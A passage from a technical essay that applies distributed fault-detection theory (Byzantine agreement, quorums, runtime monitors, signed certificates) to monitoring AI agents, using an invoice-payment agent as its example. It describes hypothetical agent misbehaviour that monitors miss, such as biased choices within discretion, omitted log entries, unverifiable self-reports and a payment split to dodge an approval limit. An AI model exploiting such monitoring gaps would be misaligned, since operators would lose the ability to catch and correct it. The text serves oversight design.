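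The table applies the formulas to ten nodes.

| Task | Cost | Condition | *f* = 3 | *f* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, with or without agreement | *f* + 2 | *f* + 2 < *n* | 5 | 8 |
| Omission, without agreement | 3*f* + 4 | *f* + 2 < *n* | 13 | 22 |
| Omission, with agreement | (*n* − 1)² | (*n* − 1)/2 < *f* < *n* − 2 | condition not met; about 70 | 81 |

With ten nodes, the condition in the last row holds only if *f* is 5, 6 or 7. For smaller *f*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov suggest leaving detection to a committee of 2*f* + 1 nodes and having everyone follow its majority, which takes roughly *n*(2*f* + 1) messages. This estimate is 70 messages for *f* = 3 and 90 for *f* = 4, so at *f* = 4 the committee wouldn't use fewer messages than the 81 that are enough for any *f* up to 7.

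Ordinary servers could easily handle this many messages for an operator of AI agents. If ten agents exchange 1,000 messages a day, the largest entry in the table comes to 81,000 messages. But the formulas ignore message length, and in this method every message carries its sender's whole history. The formulas also leave out the work of checking a history, which requires a witness to determine what the node should have done. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov mention early evidence that detecting faults only with high probability would need far fewer messages.

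### Where agent misbehaviour falls

A payment that contradicts a signed order is a commission fault. If the treasurer signs an order to pay account X and the bank holds the agent's signed instruction to pay account Y, the two documents are enough to prove that the agent misbehaved. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, produces such evidence. A user who will be away during a purchase first signs a set of constraints. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant must check it against every constraint. In a dispute, these documents and the signed receipts serve as evidence. Google released this version in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association.

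The protocol also forbids an agent to use one authorization for several purchases. If an agent does so at two shops, each shop sees a purchase that meets the constraints, so the fault is non-observable for either shop alone, but their combined records prove it. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and card networks do not normally exchange information about what a consumer authorized. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for them to access this information.

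Failing to raise a warning is an omission fault if observers can show that the agent had a reason to raise it. Suppose the invoice agent must alert the treasurer whenever a supplier changes its bank details. If the supplier announces the change in a signed e-mail and keeps a copy, the supplier and the treasurer can together show that a warning is due. Without a deadline, they can suspect the agent while no warning comes, but they cannot prove that it never will. If the agent instead learned of the change from a web page that nobody else recorded, its failure to warn is non-observable, because an agent that never saw the page would also have stayed silent.

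A wrong result from a chain of agents can prove that one of them is faulty without showing which one. Suppose that one agent extracts amounts from invoices, a second converts them to euros and a third adds them up. A treasurer who knows the right total can prove that the chain contains a faulty agent, but can't tell from the total alone which of the three it is. If each agent signs what it hands over, the treasurer can look for the step at which a correct input became a wrong output. Each agent needs its own key, because a signature from a shared key shows only that one of them signed. Many deployments lack even a shared record that is this reliable. *Right to History* (2026) examined several popular agent frameworks and found none that kept a tamper-evident, independently verifiable record of actions. Without signed handovers, an investigator can still use ordinary logs to guess which agent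 was at fault, but can't prove it to someone who doubts the logs.

A biased choice within the agent's discretion is the hardest misbehaviour to detect. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice within it. If the agent always picks a hotel chain that its developer favours, every booking still meets the instructions. Similarly, F in the sum example may send any number from 1 to 10, so it can push up the total by sending 10 every time without breaking a rule.

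Whether such a bias is a fault depends on the agent's instructions. If they allow any hotel within the budget, the agent is correct by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's definition, even if the consumer dislikes the result. If they require the hotel that suits the consumer best, the agent is faulty, but the fault is non-observable as long as some honest judgement could have led to the same booking. A language model's randomness makes more faults non-observable, because observers cannot see the random draw behind an answer, so it acts as another terminal input that could explain an odd choice.

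Cai and Phan (2025), in *GeoShield*, a fault-detection system for networks such as railways and power grids, argue that non-observable faults can be set aside because a compromised node does no harm if it behaves just as a correct one would. This is reasonable for a railway controller, whose program prescribes one output for each input. It is much less reassuring for an agent with discretion, which can cost its user money on every booking while staying within its instructions.

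### What better timing adds

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's limits on detection apply when delays have no upper bound and messages are the only evidence. A deployment can relax both assumptions.

If the longest possible delivery time is known, observers can establish an omission fault in finite time and permanently suspect the agent responsible. For example, the operator of the invoice agent could require it to warn the treasurer within ten minutes of a change in bank details. If no warning has arrived after ten minutes plus the longest delivery time, that proves a fault, at least to the treasurer.

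Other people may be less sure, because the treasurer could have received the warning and denied getting it. Cai and Phan handle this problem by blaming the link between two nodes instead of either node. Within one region of their system, every node knows when each message is due. If a message doesn't arrive, the recipient declares its link to the sender faulty, and the other nodes stop relying on that link. An operator could often avoid the ambiguity by sending warnings through a mail gateway that keeps its own log.

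Cai and Phan found no fixed limit on message delay between regions, but messages sent close together usually take about the same time. They measured successive packets on 18 routes for a day, and on every route 99.9% of the differences in delay were below about 5.2 milliseconds. If one message arrives much later than another sent at almost the same moment, somebody probably held it back on purpose. Nodes that exceed an allowance of such delays are temporarily excluded from communication between regions.

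In their system, the periodic heartbeats between regions also carry cryptographic endorsements that earlier messages were correct, and a missing or late endorsement triggers recovery. A wrong output therefore shows up as a missing heartbeat. This works because other nodes first check the output by repeating a deterministic computation, and an operator cannot simply assume that a language model's computation is deterministic.

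*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu et al., 2025) determines how often messages must arrive on time for it to be possible to prove who caused a consensus protocol to stall. It assumes that messages may miss their deadlines for up to a fraction *x* of any sufficiently long period. In each round without progress, nodes blame those whose messages are missing. When messages arrive on time, a majority never blames an honest node, so majority blame that recurs across enough rounds identifies culprits. For protocols with the best possible fault tolerance, such proof is possible if and only if *x* < 1/2 and *f* < *n*/2, where *f* is the number of faulty nodes and *n* is the total number of nodes.

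The number of culprits the protocol can identify depends on how many nodes are faulty and how often the network is unreliable. With 99 nodes, up to 39 of them faulty, and a network that is unreliable a third of the time, it can identify close to 27. Conflicting messages are much easier to deal with, because a suitable protocol can prove who sent them without any further assumption about timing, even if all but two nodes are faulty. An operator with an unreliable network should therefore expect better evidence about wrong payments than about missing warnings.

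### What better evidence adds

The simplest improvement is to add more observers. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the services an agent uses sign receipts for its actions, since the code that misbehaves may also write the agent's own log. In the sum example, this means adding F and H to *C*. For the invoice agent, the bank would sign a receipt for each payment, which a compromised agent could not forge or alter.

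An auditor can also detect misbehaviour from a missing log entry, provided the log is known to be complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a company states that a person approves certain e-mails before its agent sends them. The mail gateway recorded one such e-mail, but the authorization server's complete log contains no approval for it, which disproves the company's claim. For another e-mail, the server's log has been lost, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict.

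Confirming the claim is harder than disproving it. The agent could have sent another e-mail without approval and left it out of its own log, and all the signatures in the log would still be valid. Zhao and colleagues proved that no sound rule can confirm the claim if such an omission would leave the independent records unchanged. They also cite an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A log kept outside the agent's own software revealed all 28, while cryptographically chaining the log kept by that software revealed none.

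Evidence about the machine can reveal faults that do not show in messages. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that an operator could swap the model for a cheaper one or disable a safety filter, and the agent's action record would still be correctly signed. The proposed remedy ties the record to hardware attestation, in which a security chip certifies what software is running on a machine. An auditor could then detect the swap even if every payment looked normal. However, attestation would not expose the biased hotel bookings if the approved model is itself biased.

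## What a monitor cannot judge from a finite record or an incomplete specification

More observers, receipts and attestation give a monitor a fuller record of what an agent has done. But some rules concern what the agent will do later, and no record of the past can show that the agent has broken them.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the invoice agent's rule "never pay an unapproved account" is a safety property, because one wrong payment breaks it permanently. The rule "eventually report every suspected fraud" is a liveness property. If the agent has not reported a suspicious invoice for a year, it still has not broken this rule, because it could report the invoice tomorrow. Many ordinary rules combine the two. For example, "pay each approved invoice exactly once" forbids a second payment (safety) and requires a first one eventually (liveness).

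In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far. It therefore has to reject a partial run that breaks the rule, even if later steps might have corrected the violation, because the program could halt before taking them. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps and evaluate each run by itself. Schneider proved that any rule enforceable in this way is a safety property.

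The rule about accounts is simple to enforce. The monitor looks up the account before each payment order goes out and stops the agent if the account is not on the list. Rules about the order of events also require the monitor to keep some memory of earlier events. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor has to remember whether the program has read one.

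Under the rule that the agent must report fraud, there is never a right moment to stop the agent, and stopping it would prevent the report. Schneider gives the similar example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may halt. A monitor that can act could send an overdue fraud report itself, but it would first have to know there was fraud to report.

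Some requirements concern how different runs compare. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different. Similarly, whether a developer's commission influences an agent's hotel bookings depends on what the agent would have booked without the commission, which the record of one booking does not show.

### What a deadline changes

A deadline, as in "report every suspected fraud within 24 hours", makes the fraud rule a safety property, so a monitor with a clock can detect a breach. But Schneider pointed out that a monitor cannot enforce such a rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

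If the deadline is ten of the agent's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent before it exceeds that limit. The agent then never breaks the rule, but the fraud also goes unreported. The treasurer still benefits, because the agent makes no more payments while it is stopped. An operator who also wants the fraud reported needs an alarm that reaches a person.

Such deadlines are easy to specify for a monitor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives "a drift alarm fires within *k* steps" as an example of a rule that standard monitoring logic can express. A limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period is harder to express because the monitor has to do arithmetic on the record.

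### Rules that never get a verdict

Even a monitor that only observes cannot reach a verdict on every rule. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse monitors that give a definite answer only if no continuation of the run could change it. The table shows how this test applies to an invoice agent that runs indefinitely.

| Rule | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can it prove compliance? |
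|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unapproved account | yes | no |
| Eventually report one particular suspected fraud | no | yes |
| Eventually report every suspected fraud | no | no |
| Report one particular suspected fraud within ten steps | yes | yes |
| Report every suspected fraud within ten steps | yes | no |

The third rule has the same form as one of their examples, "every request is eventually acknowledged". Whatever has happened so far, the agent might report everything from now on, or it might never report the next fraud. A monitor for this rule would therefore never give a definite answer.

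Researchers disagree about which rules to call monitorable. The weakest definition that Amjad and colleagues compare requires only that some finite record would show whether a run obeys the rule. A stricter one requires that a definite answer remains possible whatever has happened so far. The strictest requires a definite answer for every run after finitely many steps. The rule in the third row meets none of these definitions, and only the rule in the fourth row meets the strictest. "Never pay an unapproved account" meets the middle definition, although a monitor never reaches a definite "yes" for an agent that obeys it forever.

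A monitor can also give provisional answers and revise them. For the fraud rule, it would answer "presumably broken" while a report is outstanding and "presumably kept" otherwise. Similarly, a witness suspects a silent node until the node's next message arrives. The provisional answers give the treasurer a useful list of open cases, but they don't prove that the agent broke the rule.

Many agents finish their tasks, and the record is then complete. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that blocks forbidden actions immediately and judges unfulfilled obligations when the run ends. This suits a coding task that takes an afternoon. But an invoice agent may run for months, so its operator would have to declare an end, such as the close of each business day, which would in effect set a deadline for the agent's obligations.

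A crash can also keep a monitor from reaching a verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) allows for runs that stop as well as runs that go on forever. If a monitor cannot assume that another step will come, it can guarantee a verdict on every run only for trivial rules, which every run satisfies or every run breaks. For example, if an agent crashes four steps into a ten-step deadline, the tenth step never comes, so the monitor cannot rule that the deadline was missed. A heartbeat or a deadline set in hours would help in this case.

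### The letter and the spirit of the rules

A fault is a departure from a specification, so a monitor cannot find a fault in behavior that the specification does not rule out. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a shared storage system whose users may declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow "zero", a user who contributes nothing defeats the purpose of the system without committing a fault. Once the rules state a minimum, a detector can expose anyone who refuses to store that much.

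If a protocol allows deadlock, in which nodes wait for each other forever, fault detection will not help, because every node has followed the protocol. If the designers change the protocol so that nodes that follow it cannot deadlock, a node can cause a deadlock only by breaking the rules, and a detector can find that node.

Instructions in ordinary language leave many such gaps. Suppose the invoice agent needs a manager's approval for payments above €10,000, and it settles a €12,000 invoice in two payments of €6,000. Neither payment needed approval under the instructions as written, but the manager would object. The operator can close this gap by applying the limit to the invoice instead of the payment, but only after someone has noticed the gap.

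Li and colleagues found gaps like this in skills, the packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. NVIDIA's instructions for submitting jobs to a shared computing cluster set no limit on retries, and in a test with mock tools, an agent kept resubmitting jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged that such retries could be expensive. In a Cloudflare package, an example contradicted the package's own rule about handling secrets.

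One response is to tell agents to follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, its models should give priority to "the letter and spirit" of those with higher authority, and that agents have to fill in details their instructions leave out. An agent under such an instruction might well be at fault for splitting the payment. But monitoring it would then require a person or a language model to judge what the manager intended. Two reasonable reviewers may disagree about that, though they would agree on whether an account number is on a list.

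### Inputs that nobody can check

A monitor may also have a precise rule but lack the facts to apply it. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The message is correctly formatted and has a valid signature, and a correct station would have sent the same message in a real gale. To find the fault, somebody would need readings from nearby stations or a satellite image.

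Like the weather station, the invoice agent sometimes reports things that only it observed. It may state that it telephoned a supplier and that the supplier confirmed a new bank account. The rule "telephone the supplier before changing an account" is clear, but the agent's statement looks the same whether or not it made the call. The telephone company's records would show whether there was a call but not what the supplier said, so the treasurer might also want the supplier's signed confirmation.

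Outsiders can also put false information in the record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rules that make finer distinctions depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. A rule might permit payment to any account that appears in an e-mail from the supplier. A thief could then make a fraudulent payment look compliant by getting a forged e-mail into the record. A fixed list of approved accounts is cruder, but the thief cannot change it by sending an e-mail.

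### How much partial rules can settle

Formal rules are still useful for agents with informal instructions. An operator can check that every payment has an invoice, that no invoice has two payments and that each account is on the approved list without formalizing "use good judgement". The misread column in the supplier file would break the last rule, whatever the agent's other instructions mean.

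In Li and colleagues' experiment with this approach, a language model translates a skill's written instructions into formal rules about tool calls, and an automatic solver then checks the agent's record against the rules. They tested the monitor on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke the instructions, and compared it with three alternatives.

| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
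|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec, which judges each action as the agent proposes it | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which permits only listed tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole record | 48 | 5 |

In many of these runs, each action was acceptable by itself and the fault was a missing earlier step, which helps explain why the tools that judge single actions did badly. On AgentDojo, a test set in which a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations and the language-model judge caught 297. Li and colleagues took the 152 runs from tasks they had selected because the instructions contained an enforceable rule, so the results do not show how much of a typical agent's instructions a monitor can formalize.

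In one run that the monitor missed, the agent called a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The record contained only the call to the script, not the steps inside it. Schneider had warned about this problem, noting that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way the program can send one. In one of the false alarms, the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

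*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that Agent-C, which prevents a model from generating actions that break formal rules about their order, achieved 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks. This is strong evidence that a monitor can enforce such rules once somebody has written them, but it does not show that the rules for a new task will be complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the task ends safely. If a monitor stops the invoice agent after it has marked an invoice as paid but before it has sent the money, the supplier may wait a long time for payment.

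### When the monitors are faulty

So far we have assumed that the monitor is reliable. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, several monitors each see part of what happened, and up to *t* of them may be faulty. They exchange reports over a network with no limit on delay, and every correct monitor must end up with the complete record and nothing else. Whether this is possible depends on *x*, the smallest number of monitors that saw any one event.

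If faulty monitors can only crash, the task is solvable exactly when at least *t* + 1 monitors record each event (*x* ≥ *t* + 1). Each monitor waits for reports from all but *t* of the monitors, counting its own, so it receives at least one report from a monitor that recorded any given event. If *t* or fewer monitors recorded a payment, they might all crash before reporting it.

If faulty monitors can send false reports, the condition becomes *x* ≥ 2*t* + 1. A monitor then accepts an event it did not see only if *t* + 1 others report it, since at least one of them must not be faulty. Up to *t* of the monitors that saw a real event may report that it did not happen, so 2*t* + 1 must see it to guarantee *t* + 1 correct reports.

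The proof that fewer witnesses are not enough compares three situations. The simplest version has five monitors, one of which is faulty, and two monitors see each payment. Two of the five saw only an undisputed payment. Of the other three, A reports payment 2, B reports payment 3 and C reports payment 1.

| Disputed payments really made | Faulty monitor | What it saw | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
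| 1 and 2 | B | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | C | 2 and 3 | 1 |

The reports are identical in all three situations, so the two monitors with no stake in the dispute cannot tell which payments are real. Waiting longer doesn't help, because no more information is coming.

Signed bank receipts would prevent a monitor from inventing a payment, but not from hiding one. For example, two monitors might see a payment, but one is faulty and doesn't report it, and the other's report is late. The remaining monitors can't wait indefinitely for the late report, because its sender might be the faulty one, so they may close the record without the payment. If receipts are signed and there is also a known limit on delay, the monitors can safely wait, and *t* + 1 witnesses per payment are enough when up to *t* monitors may be faulty. With one potentially faulty monitor, an operator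 would then need two witnesses per payment instead of three.

Someone outside the group, such as an auditor, also has to decide which monitors to believe. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the auditor needs *t* + 1 matching verdicts, because *t* faulty monitors could all give the same false verdict. For many rules, a monitor needs the complete record to establish compliance. If the rule is "Never pay an unapproved account", for example, any missing entry might be a forbidden payment. One forbidden payment is enough to establish a breach, even if the rest of the record is missing.

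One example from practice is Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to programs on blockchains. A leader collects signed price observations from the nodes and chooses which observations to include in a report, and the network publishes only the median. A security analysis found that a faulty leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace. For efficiency, the network does not reconstruct the full set of observations, so an auditor cannot compare the leader's selection with it.

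For an operator of AI agents, the number of monitors matters less than how many of them watch each event. If ten monitors each watch a different supplier, none of them can make up for a faulty monitor, because no other monitor watches the same events. Three monitors that all watch every payment protect against one faulty monitor, but only if the other two work correctly. That is doubtful when all three run on the same language model, since they may make the same mistake.

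## Detecting faults by comparing several nodes

A monitor that watches a single node needs a rule for what counts as correct. When several nodes do the same work, a difference between their outputs is evidence of a fault even without such a rule. If an operator runs three copies of the invoice agent and one misreads the supplier file, its payment order will list a different account from the other two, and the operator can see the mismatch without a list of approved accounts.

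Three copies are enough to tolerate one faulty copy if something reliable gives each of them the same invoice and counts their votes. The problem is harder when the nodes have to do this themselves, because a faulty node can tell its peers different things. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one in this case, although engineers had generally assumed they could.

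### Three generals and one traitor

In the version Lamport and colleagues published two years later, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. The table shows two situations in which the messages are unsigned.

| Traitor | Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
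|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "the order was retreat" |
| Commander | attack | retreat | "the order was retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both rows. It must attack in the top row, where the commander is loyal, and because it can't tell the two rows apart, it also attacks in the bottom row. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat in the bottom row, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

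Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose that some method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists. The same reasoning applies to any group of 3*f* or fewer generals with *f* traitors, so the minimum is 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues proved that this minimum applies even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

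Four generals can agree on an order despite one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values received. If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies, the other two each hold "attack", "attack" and "retreat", so they attack. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and receive the same three values, so they make the same choice whatever the commander sent. This takes 9 messages. Seven generals with two traitors need another round of relaying and 156 messages.

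### Why quorums overlap

Many later protocols decide by collecting signed votes from a quorum, a set of nodes large enough for its agreement to count as a decision. These protocols also need at least 3*f* + 1 nodes, and the reason is easier to understand here.

Up to *f* of the *n* nodes may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*. Two quorums of that size share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* nodes. Faulty nodes may vote for two conflicting decisions, but correct nodes vote only once, so the overlap must contain at least one correct node. That requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With exactly 3*f* + 1 nodes, a quorum has 2*f* + 1 members and any two quorums share at least *f* + 1.

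Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, vote on each payment, at most one of them is faulty, and a quorum is three votes. If A, B and C approve a payment to account X, a rival payment to account Y would need votes from at least two of those three. If B is faulty, it can vote for both payments, and D may honestly vote for Y because it never heard about X. But A and C won't vote a second time, so Y gets at most two votes.

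In *Byzantine quorum systems* (1998), Malkhi and Reiter applied this reasoning to stored data. One client writes a value to a quorum of servers, and another later reads from a different quorum, where some correct servers may still hold an old value. The two quorums must overlap by an amount that depends on how the reader recognizes the current value.

| How the reader chooses among the replies | Servers needed | Servers and quorum size for *f* = 1 | For *f* = 2 |
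|---|---|---|---|
| Newest value with a valid signature | 3*f* + 1 | 4, quorum 3 | 7, quorum 5 |
| Newest value that at least *f* + 1 servers report | 4*f* + 1 | 5, quorum 4 | 9, quorum 7 |
| Most common value | 5*f* | 5, quorum 4 | 10, quorum 8 |

With signatures, one correct and current server in the overlap is enough, because faulty servers can't forge a newer value. Without signatures, the reader needs *f* + 1 matching replies, for the same reason as Rodríguez and colleagues' monitors, so the overlap must contain at least 2*f* + 1 servers. The last method needs the most servers, but its readers don't need to know *f*. Malkhi and Reiter thought this could be useful against attackers, who would otherwise learn from any client how many servers they have to corrupt.

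### Hiding a fault and finding it

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov distinguish masking, which hides the symptoms of a limited number of faults from users, from detection, which identifies the faulty components so that somebody can repair them. A system can mask a fault without detecting which component caused it. In the example with four generals, Lieutenant 2 may receive "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. Either Lieutenant 3 is lying or the commander sent Lieutenant 3 a different order. Lieutenant 2 correctly attacks in either case, but never learns who the traitor is.

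Masking alone can therefore leave an operator worse informed than before. In a group of seven nodes that tolerates two faults, one or two faulty nodes change nothing that users see, and all seven may still answer their pings. A third fault can then produce a wrong decision without any warning that the group could tolerate no more faults.

*Fault Detection for Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Alvisi, Malkhi and colleagues, 2001) presents an alarm for this situation. A client reading the data can count how many servers returned the accepted value and estimate how likely such a low count would be if nothing were wrong. It can't report every server that returns a different value, because a correct server that missed the last write also does that.

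In one example, each read or write uses a quorum of 76 servers chosen at random from 101. Two quorums share about 57 servers on average and never fewer than 51. The reader raises an alarm if 53 or fewer replies match the accepted value, which happens in 1.9% of reads when every server is correct. If five servers are faulty, a single read raises the alarm about 35% of the time, and six reads raise it at least once 92% of the time. By the same arithmetic, six reads of a healthy system would raise at least one false alarm about 11% of the time, so an operator should probably wait for repeated alarms before acting.

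Such an alarm applies to the whole group and gives little indication of which servers are faulty. In an improved version that identifies them, each writer stores the value with a list of the servers it wrote to. Every server on the list should have the current value, so any that returns something else to a reader is faulty. With the most common overlap of 57 servers, five faulty servers would cause an alarm in about 98.6% of single reads, and a healthy system would cause none.

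These figures assume that clients never lie, that no write is in progress during a read, and that faulty servers give wrong answers every time. Alvisi and colleagues left servers that misbehave only occasionally to later work. A misread column that affects one supplier in fifty would be that kind of fault. The replies are also unsigned, so a reader that detects a fault cannot prove it to anyone else.

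### Two certificates that conflict

Signed votes can prove to outsiders which nodes misbehaved. Many protocols attach a certificate to each decision, made up of a quorum's signed votes. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) explains how two conflicting certificates identify the nodes that misbehaved. Any two quorums share at least *f* + 1 nodes, so at least *f* + 1 nodes must have signed votes in both certificates.

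Suppose A, B and C sign a certificate approving account X for an invoice, while B, C and D sign another approving account Y for the same invoice. Anyone who holds both certificates can see that B and C voted twice. The certificates provide no such evidence against A or D, who each voted once.

Two nodes had to lie to produce these certificates, although the group was built to tolerate only one. If B alone had lied, account Y would not have received a third vote, and there would be no second certificate to compare. Comparing certificates can therefore identify the lying nodes after masking has failed, but may reveal nothing while masking still works.

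Collecting the evidence is harder than the example suggests, because most protocols vote in several rounds. A correct node that supported X in one round may switch to Y in a later one if its peers' messages justify the change. Two certificates from different rounds can therefore share signers who did nothing wrong, so an investigator also needs the messages that justified each switch. *Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) studies a family of widely used protocols that includes PBFT, Tendermint and HotStuff, and proves that attaching only messages of limited age to later ones is not enough to identify the culprits. Different sets of culprits can cause disagreements that the correct nodes cannot tell apart.

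The Polygraph protocol needs signed messages from at most the two previous rounds. If fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, the correct ones agree. If correct nodes ever reach different decisions, each of them eventually obtains proof against at least a third of all nodes. The protocol can't guarantee proof against more, since a third is enough to cause a disagreement and any other faulty nodes can avoid detection by staying silent. No protocol can guarantee the proof before a disagreement occurs. If nodes could always obtain it in time, they would check for it before deciding and never disagree, which is impossible once a third of them may be faulty. On 80 machines spread over several continents, a blockchain built on Polygraph still processed more than 10,000 transactions per second.

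Small design choices can destroy the evidence. Some protocols save space with threshold signatures, which combine many votes into one short signature. This proves that enough nodes voted but doesn't show which ones. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) compares four well-known protocols and several variants, each designed to tolerate *t* faulty nodes. In the best cases, the records of a single honest node are enough to prove that *t* + 1 particular nodes misbehaved, provided that no more than 2*t* nodes are faulty. In three of the variants, faulty nodes can break agreement and leave no evidence. One of these is a version of PBFT that replaces signatures with message authentication codes, which are faster to compute. The sender and receiver share a secret key, so the receiver could have made up the message, and it proves nothing to anyone else.

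The limit of 2*t* matters most to an outside auditor. In a group of four, three faulty nodes form a quorum by themselves and can produce a complete history without an honest node. Civit and colleagues point out that a separate client can't hold the nodes to account when two thirds or more of them are faulty. Polygraph avoids this limit only because the nodes that seek the proof also take part in the protocol.

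Many company systems use protocols such as Raft and Paxos, which need fewer resources but assume that nodes can only crash. These protocols decide by simple majority. In a group of five, two majorities may share only one node, so a single node that sends false messages can be enough to break agreement. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds signatures and linked records to such protocols, so that if nodes' logs conflict, an auditor who collects their records can identify at least one faulty node and prove its fault. In tests, Raft with these additions kept 87.8% of its peak throughput, and each request took 44 milliseconds longer. In a trial version of a central bank's digital currency, running over a wide-area network, it kept 97.8%. For a company that already runs Raft, adding these records may be much easier than switching to a protocol that masks Byzantine faults, but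 one faulty node can still break agreement.

An operator can also make conflicting decisions harder to produce by requiring larger quorums. Civit, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* that a protocol designed for *t* faults among *n* nodes can't guarantee agreement once *n* − 2*t* nodes are faulty, unless the network is synchronous. That is the smallest possible overlap between two quorums of *n* − *t* nodes. With ten approving agents and quorums of seven, four misbehaving agents could approve two conflicting payments. With quorums of nine, it would take eight, but two silent agents would be enough to stop all payments. For irreversible transfers, an operator may well prefer that risk, especially since a liveness check can find a silent agent.

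In Freitas de Souza and colleagues' design for replicated services, once there is proof that some nodes have misbehaved, the remaining nodes remove them, admit replacements and merge the conflicting records. The service keeps running throughout as long as more than half of its current nodes are correct. Merging can combine two conflicting lists of approved suppliers, but it doesn't reverse a bank transfer to the wrong account.

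Certificates reveal only nodes that contradict themselves. If all four agents misread the same column, they will sign a single certificate for the wrong account, leaving no conflict to investigate. Freitas de Souza and colleagues deliberately accept this limit. Log audits find more faults by checking every step a node takes against its algorithm, but they can require a lot of resources.

### Turning misbehaviour into a crash

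An operator can also use a comparison to stop a faulty agent instead of outvoting it. Schneider's 1984 paper *Byzantine Generals in Action* describes how to build a fail-stop processor, which halts before any other processor can see the result of an error. Other processors can tell that it has halted and can still read part of its storage. This would turn an error into a halt, which liveness checks are designed to detect.

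The unit consists of *k* + 1 machines that all run the same program and 2*k* + 1 machines that store its results, where *k* is the number of faults it can withstand. For an invoice agent with *k* = 1, that means two copies of the agent and three storage servers. A payment would go through as follows:

1. Both copies work out the payment order and send it to all three servers.
2. The servers make sure that they all received the same order from each copy, since a faulty copy might send them different ones.
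3. If the two orders are identical, the servers record the payment, and the bank may carry it out.
4. If the orders differ or one is missing, the servers set a flag that marks the unit as failed, tell both copies to halt and accept no more orders from them.

Two copies can detect one fault, because a correct copy will not confirm a wrong order, but they cannot determine which copy is wrong, so both halt. Schneider suggests running diagnostics on all the halted machines and returning those that pass to service. The three servers let readers take the majority if one is faulty, and a copy halts only when two servers tell it to.

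A faulty copy may ignore the order to halt and keep answering pings, so the monitor should read the flag or treat the pair as alive only if both copies answer. If Kubernetes automatically restarts the pair after each halt and one copy still misreads the file, the copies will disagree again at the next affected invoice, and the cause may go uninvestigated.

The cost is considerable. One unit needs 3*k* + 2 machines (Schneider's paper prints 3*k* + 1, but its two groups add up to one more), which is five for *k* = 1. Voting among 2*k* + 1 copies needs only three and keeps working through the fault. Halting becomes cheaper when many units share their storage servers. If *N* tasks must keep running, *k* units stand by as spares and each storage server can serve *S* units, Schneider's formula gives

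(*N* + *k*)(*k* + 1) + ⌈(*N* + *k*)/*S*⌉(2*k* + 1) machines,

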